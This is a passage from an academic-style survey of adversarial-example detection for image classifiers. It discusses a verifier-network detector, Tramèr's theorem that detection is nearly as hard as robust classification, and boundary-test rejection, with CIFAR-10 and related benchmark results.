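This experiment is the most direct evidence that a detector can identify adversarial inputs, which adversarial training does not do. The two defences complement each other because both force an attacker to alter the image more. But the experiment tests only one attack, with one adjustable setting. Zhao and colleagues dismiss a more direct attack on the step count as infeasible because the count has no gradient. An attacker could try to work around the missing gradient with BPDA, or push the image towards a region where the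 network's answer is stable.

The 72% and 3% also count only images that the classifier gets wrong, so they don't measure how well the step count detects altered images that are still classified correctly. An altered cat still labelled "cat" may have moved closer to the boundary, so the step count could in principle reveal it. The step count would also falsely flag clean images close to a boundary, and an adversarially trained network has many such images.

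### A second classifier as a verifier

Many early detectors failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade the detector. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) therefore train their detector on such attacks. They copy an ordinary classifier and adversarially train only the copy, which they call the verifier. The user receives the original classifier's label, and the verifier is used only to check whether its output agrees with that label.

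If $\hat{y}$ is the classifier's label and $\pi_v(\hat{y} \mid x)$ is the probability that the verifier gives to that label, the suspicion score is

$$A(x) = 1 - \pi_v(\hat{y} \mid x)$$

Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". If the verifier still classifies the image as a cat and gives "dog" a probability of 0.05, the score is 0.95 and the system rejects the image. Each label has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of clean images with that label score above it.

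The attack used in training pushes the classifier towards a chosen wrong label, pushes the verifier away from the correct one, and makes the values in the classifier's later layers resemble those of a clean image of the wrong class. The verifier learns to give each attacked image the label of its benign original. It also trains on clean images, with a penalty when its probabilities differ from the original classifier's. So the verifier is an adversarially trained classifier in the usual sense.

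This arrangement keeps the accuracy of the ordinary classifier. On a balanced set of clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier was 93.4% accurate and the verifier 85.7%, so using the verifier alone would have lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. When used as a check, the verifier rejects about 5.6% of clean images.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system only on successful adversarial inputs. The attacks were designed with knowledge of both networks, to fool the classifier and lower the suspicion score at the same time. The L∞ limit was 8/255 and the L2 limit was 3.0. The photographs in STL-10 are similar to those in CIFAR-10 but larger, at 96 by 96 pixels.

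| Dataset | Adaptive attack | AUC | Caught at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, L∞ | 0.791 | 38.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 0.645 | 2.7% |
| SVHN | PGD, L∞ | 0.808 | 41.7% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 0.715 | 2.4% |
| STL-10 | PGD, L∞ | 0.799 | 46.9% |
| STL-10 | Carlini–Wagner style, L2 | 0.879 | 62.0% |

Despite an AUC of 0.79, the verifier catches only about two in five of these attacks on CIFAR-10 at a usable false-positive rate, and 21.5% at a 1% false-positive rate. Results were nearly identical for two other L∞ attacks, one based on AutoAttack, so the verifier did not simply memorise the PGD images from its training.

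Vashagh and Razavi-Far's method still does much better than the four standard detectors they also attacked on CIFAR-10, each with an attack aimed at its own score. Those detectors used confidence, a related score computed from all the logits, or values from the inner layers. None reached an AUC above 0.04, far worse than guessing. Training on adaptive attacks accounts for the difference. When they removed it from their own method, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01 in the run they used for the comparison. Imitating inner-layer values, another part of the method, did not help detection. The average AUC on CIFAR-10 was higher without it, at 0.832, though the verifier's clean accuracy was lower.

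Under L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the verifier caught fewer images than random flagging at the same rate would have. The L2 limit of 3.0 may explain much of this. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.7, so the limit allows changes much larger than any used in training. An STL-10 image has 27,648 values, and changing them all by the same amount gives a length of about 5.2. Even at its limit, the L2 attack on STL-10 was therefore smaller than the attacks used in training, which fits the much better result there.

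The score depends on disagreement between the two networks, so the system detects an attack only when it fools the ordinary classifier but not the verifier. If both networks label an altered image of a cat "cat", the score is as low as for a clean image, and the system accepts it without a flag. This would happen more often if a second adversarially trained network replaced the ordinary classifier, and the user would receive more correct labels but fewer warnings. If the attack makes both networks label the image "dog", the score is also low, and the system accepts the wrong label. On CIFAR-10, 57% of the successful adaptive PGD attacks passed the verifier's thresholds.

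## A proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many detectors stop the attacks their designers expected but fail against attackers who adapt. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Tramèr proved that a detector that resists every attack up to a limit ε can be converted into a classifier that resists every attack up to ε/2, and that the reverse also holds. The two tasks are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two and the computation needed for the conversion. Researchers had largely assumed that flagging an altered image was easier than labelling it correctly.

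### Robust risk with detection

A detector here means a classifier that can return a rejection, written ⊥, instead of a label. It succeeds on a test image if it labels the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the limit. Its robust risk with detection is the share of images on which it fails:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x})\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\big\{f(x)\neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x})\notin\{y,\bot\}\big\}\Big]$$

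Here $\hat{x}$ is the altered image and $d$ is a distance, such as the L∞ norm of the change. Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything has zero robust accuracy. On an altered image, the only error is a wrong label that is not rejected. A correct label counts as a success whether or not the detector flags the image, so a perfectly robust classifier that never rejects anything would have zero risk, even though it never identifies an altered image.

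The definition also covers an ordinary classifier paired with a separate detector. Such a system fails on an image only if the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector flags the clean version, or the detector misses a successful attack. Its risk is therefore at most the sum of the rates of these three errors. With rates of 5%, 5% and 10%, robust accuracy with detection is at least 80%.

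### From a detector to a classifier

The classifier that Tramèr builds from a detector works as follows on an input $\hat{x}$:

1. Run the detector. If it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for an image within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$ that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

In an invented example, an image is a single pixel value, with the clean cat at 100 and the clean dog at 110. The detector labels 99 to 101 "cat" and 109 to 111 "dog", and rejects everything else. It is robust at a limit of 8 levels, because the attacker can raise the cat only to 108 and lower the dog only to 102. The classifier built from it is robust at 4 levels. If the attacker moves the cat to 104, the detector rejects it, but the search from 100 to 108 finds accepted values at 100 and 101, both labelled "cat". No classifier could be robust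 at 8 levels here, because 105 could be an altered cat or an altered dog, and a classifier must label it one or the other instead of rejecting it as the detector does.

The general proof assumes that the new classifier gives a wrong label to some $\hat{x}$ within ε/2 of a clean image $x$, and shows that the detector must then fail on $x$ too. Suppose the wrong label came from an image $x'$ that the search found. By the triangle inequality,

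$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is a permitted alteration of $x$ that the detector accepts and labels wrongly. If the wrong label came from $\hat{x}$ itself, then the detector accepts and mislabels $\hat{x}$, which is even closer to $x$. If the classifier had to guess, the detector rejects every image within ε/2 of $\hat{x}$, including the clean image $x$, and rejecting a clean image also counts as a failure. The classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the detector's at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

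Error-correcting codes have the same property. A code that sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111 can detect two flipped bits, because turning one codeword into the other takes three flips. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearer codeword. In Tramèr's analogy, the clean images are the codewords, the attacker's change is the noise, and the search in step 2 is the decoding.

Some limits on classifiers therefore also apply to detectors. On the synthetic data of Tsipras and colleagues, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under attack at ε = 0.08, so any detector with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy with detection at ε = 0.16. (The theorem supports doubling ε here, although Tramèr's text halves it.) Results showing that robust classifiers are hard to compute do not extend to detectors, because the classifier constructed in the proof may need an enormous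 amount of computation.

### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction turns a classifier into a detector that rejects an input if any image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepts an altered image $\hat{x}$ that has a wrong label and is within ε of the clean image $x$. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. Since the detector accepted $\hat{x}$, the classifier gives the halfway point the same wrong label, so it is not robust to changes of size ε/2 on $x$. Tramèr states the theorem for any distance measure, although the proof needs a halfway point, which the L∞ and L2 norms provide.

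In this direction, the detector's clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, because the detector also rejects clean images within ε/2 of a decision boundary.

### Checking published claims

Tramèr compares two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10. Defence A is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. Defence B can reject inputs and has 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. The two theorems show that these claims are equivalent, apart from the computation required. Yet B looks more believable, and most readers would doubt A because the best known figure at 4/255, without outside data, was about 79%.

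The 79% is now out of date, but RobustBench doesn't provide a direct replacement because it tests L∞ robustness on CIFAR-10 only at 8/255. Its leading model has 73.71% robust accuracy at that limit and 93.68% clean accuracy, so its accuracy at 4/255 must fall between the two. The model Tramèr used allows a rough estimate. It comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), where the strongest models without outside data have about 88.5% clean accuracy and 64% at 8/255. The 79% at 4/255 means that halving the limit recovered about 60% of that difference. The same proportion would put today's leader at about 86%, so Defence B would still be surprising, but much less so than in 2022.

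Tramèr argues that the classifier in the first theorem would be a breakthrough even though it is far too slow to build, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness without more data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the shortfall is in generalising to new ones. The construction uses no more training data than the detector did and does all its extra computation after training. Bartoldson and colleagues have since shown that more computation does help, but they used it to train larger networks on more images.

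Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. For those that reported only error rates, he used the sum of three rates to calculate a lower bound on the claimed accuracy. Five of the CIFAR-10 results are below, from Feinman and colleagues, Raghuram and colleagues, *NIC* (Ma and Liu, 2019), *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2019) and *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019).

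| Detector | Limit ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NIC* | 4/255 (L∞) | at least 96% | 85% |
| *When Not to Classify* | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |

In 12 of the 14 cases, the claim implied a classifier better than any known. Tramèr calls these claims far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but not for the one by Feinman and colleagues, or for an ImageNet detector that implied 7% accuracy when the best known was 5%. The claim in *NIC* still looks implausible, because it implies 96% accuracy under attack at 2/255, more than RobustBench's leader reaches on clean images. Raghuram and colleagues also tested MNIST at an L2 limit of 8.9, which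 is greater than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of another class, so an attacker can replace one digit with another.

The main cause is weak testing. Most of the papers used fixed attacks that did not account for the detector, and Tramèr read their results as if they held against every attack. A claim to stop only particular attacks does not conflict with the theorem, but later attacks broke many of these detectors. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) had already bypassed ten detection methods, many of which failed even against attackers who did not know which defence was in use.

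Certified defences avoid this problem, because they come with a proof that no permitted change can produce an accepted wrong answer. Tramèr compared the certified classifier of *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020) with the certified detector of *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (2021):

| Limit for the detector | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of the classifier at half the limit |
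|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The match is striking, but it rests on two pairs of numbers from the same period. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) has since raised certified accuracy at 8/255 to 41.78%, above the 33% in the table. Tramèr also considers the comparison less meaningful for certified defences, since unlimited computation would clearly help them. With it, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every permitted image.

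### The boundary test on adversarially trained networks

The reverse theorem lets an adversarially trained classifier reject inputs without retraining. To cover attacks up to 8/255, the system searches all images within 4/255 of the input and rejects the input if any of them gets a different label from it. For the model behind the 79% figure, robust accuracy with detection at 8/255 would be at least 79%, compared with about 64% without rejection. Clean accuracy would fall from about 88.5% to 79%.

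An exact search is infeasible because there are far too many images to check. PGD can approximate the search, but if it misses a differently labelled image, the system accepts an input that it should reject. A certified classifier accepts an input only if it can prove that the label is constant nearby, so it makes the opposite error and rejects some inputs that are safe.

Even an exact search would not identify altered images. Suppose a picture of a cat is 20 levels from the nearest boundary. An attack that changes its pixel values by up to 8 levels leaves it at least 12 levels away, so the system accepts it as "cat". The system also rejects an unaltered photograph that is 3 levels from a boundary.

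Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, built the test with ten steps of PGD. They also generalised the reverse theorem for classifiers with two classes. If the search covers a fraction δ of the limit, the risk with detection at ε is at most the classifier's robust risk at

$$\varepsilon' = \max(\delta,\,1-\delta)\,\varepsilon$$

The guarantee is strongest at δ = 1/2, which is Tramèr's case. For some simple data, provably no detector can do better, so the factor of two cannot be improved in general.

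In practice they chose a much smaller search, because a search to 4/255 would reject too many clean images. On CIFAR-10 it covered 0.0055, or about 1.4 levels, which rejected about 5% of the clean images that the network labelled correctly. With an exact search, the guarantee at 8/255 would then be only the classifier's accuracy at about 6.6/255. They attacked the system with methods designed for it, including a version of BPDA that looks for a wrong label that survives the search. The comparison sets confidence thresholds at the same 5% rejection rate:

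| Training and rejection rule | Accuracy with detection, 8/255 | Accuracy with detection, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, low confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% |
| PGD training, boundary test | 56.7% | 17.1% |
| TRADES, low confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% |
| TRADES, boundary test | 57.1% | 21.9% |
| CCAT | 27.7% | 8.8% |

The boundary test scored about seven points higher than confidence with both kinds of training. Its results easily pass Tramèr's check, since a score of 57% at 8/255 implies only a classifier that scores 57% at 4/255. CCAT, Stutz and colleagues' method of training for low confidence on altered images, did far worse than in its original tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their stronger attacks.

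Chen and colleagues also object to the measure because it never counts rejecting an altered image as an error, however small the change. On MNIST, with changes limited to 0.4, CCAT reached 75.5% robust accuracy with detection and rejected under 2% of clean images. Yet for 99.3% of test images, it rejected some altered version within 0.02 of the original. An attacker could use this to make a self-driving car's sign reader reject nearly every sign. When they counted rejections of changes up to 5% of the limit as errors, CCAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to zero, while the boundary test's figures at 8/255 did not change.

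Another test of the same rule gives a less certain gain. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) searched to 2/255 around inputs to a small PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, which had 44.8% accuracy under AutoAttack without rejection. They report 63.4% with rejection in their main comparison but 45.8% in a separate comparison of attacks, so the gain could be from 1 to 19 points. They reached 73.9% by also training the network on the unlabelled test inputs, and point out that this is below Tramèr's 79%. But Tramèr's proof assumes a fixed detector, so it does not strictly apply to theirs, which changes with the inputs it receives.

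### Beyond fixed classifiers and small changes

The theorems assume an attacker who can find the worst permitted change, so they don't establish how well a detector does against an attacker with limited computation or no knowledge of the defence. They also apply only to distances that obey the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches counts the contiguous pixels an attacker may overwrite and violates this inequality, so Tramèr leaves patches as an open problem.

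*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares detecting an adversarial input with mitigating it, which means still giving a correct answer, when attackers and defenders have limited computation. The two are equivalent for classification in this setting as well. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and Goldwasser also construct a generative task, where many outputs can be correct, for which mitigation is possible but detection is not.

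The October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) proves that a defence that computes more after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every fixed, published model. This bears on Tramèr's doubt that extra computation helps. The proof again relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the paper uses it to separate generative tasks from classification. It is still unknown whether a longer search at test time would make a CIFAR-10 classifier much more robust.
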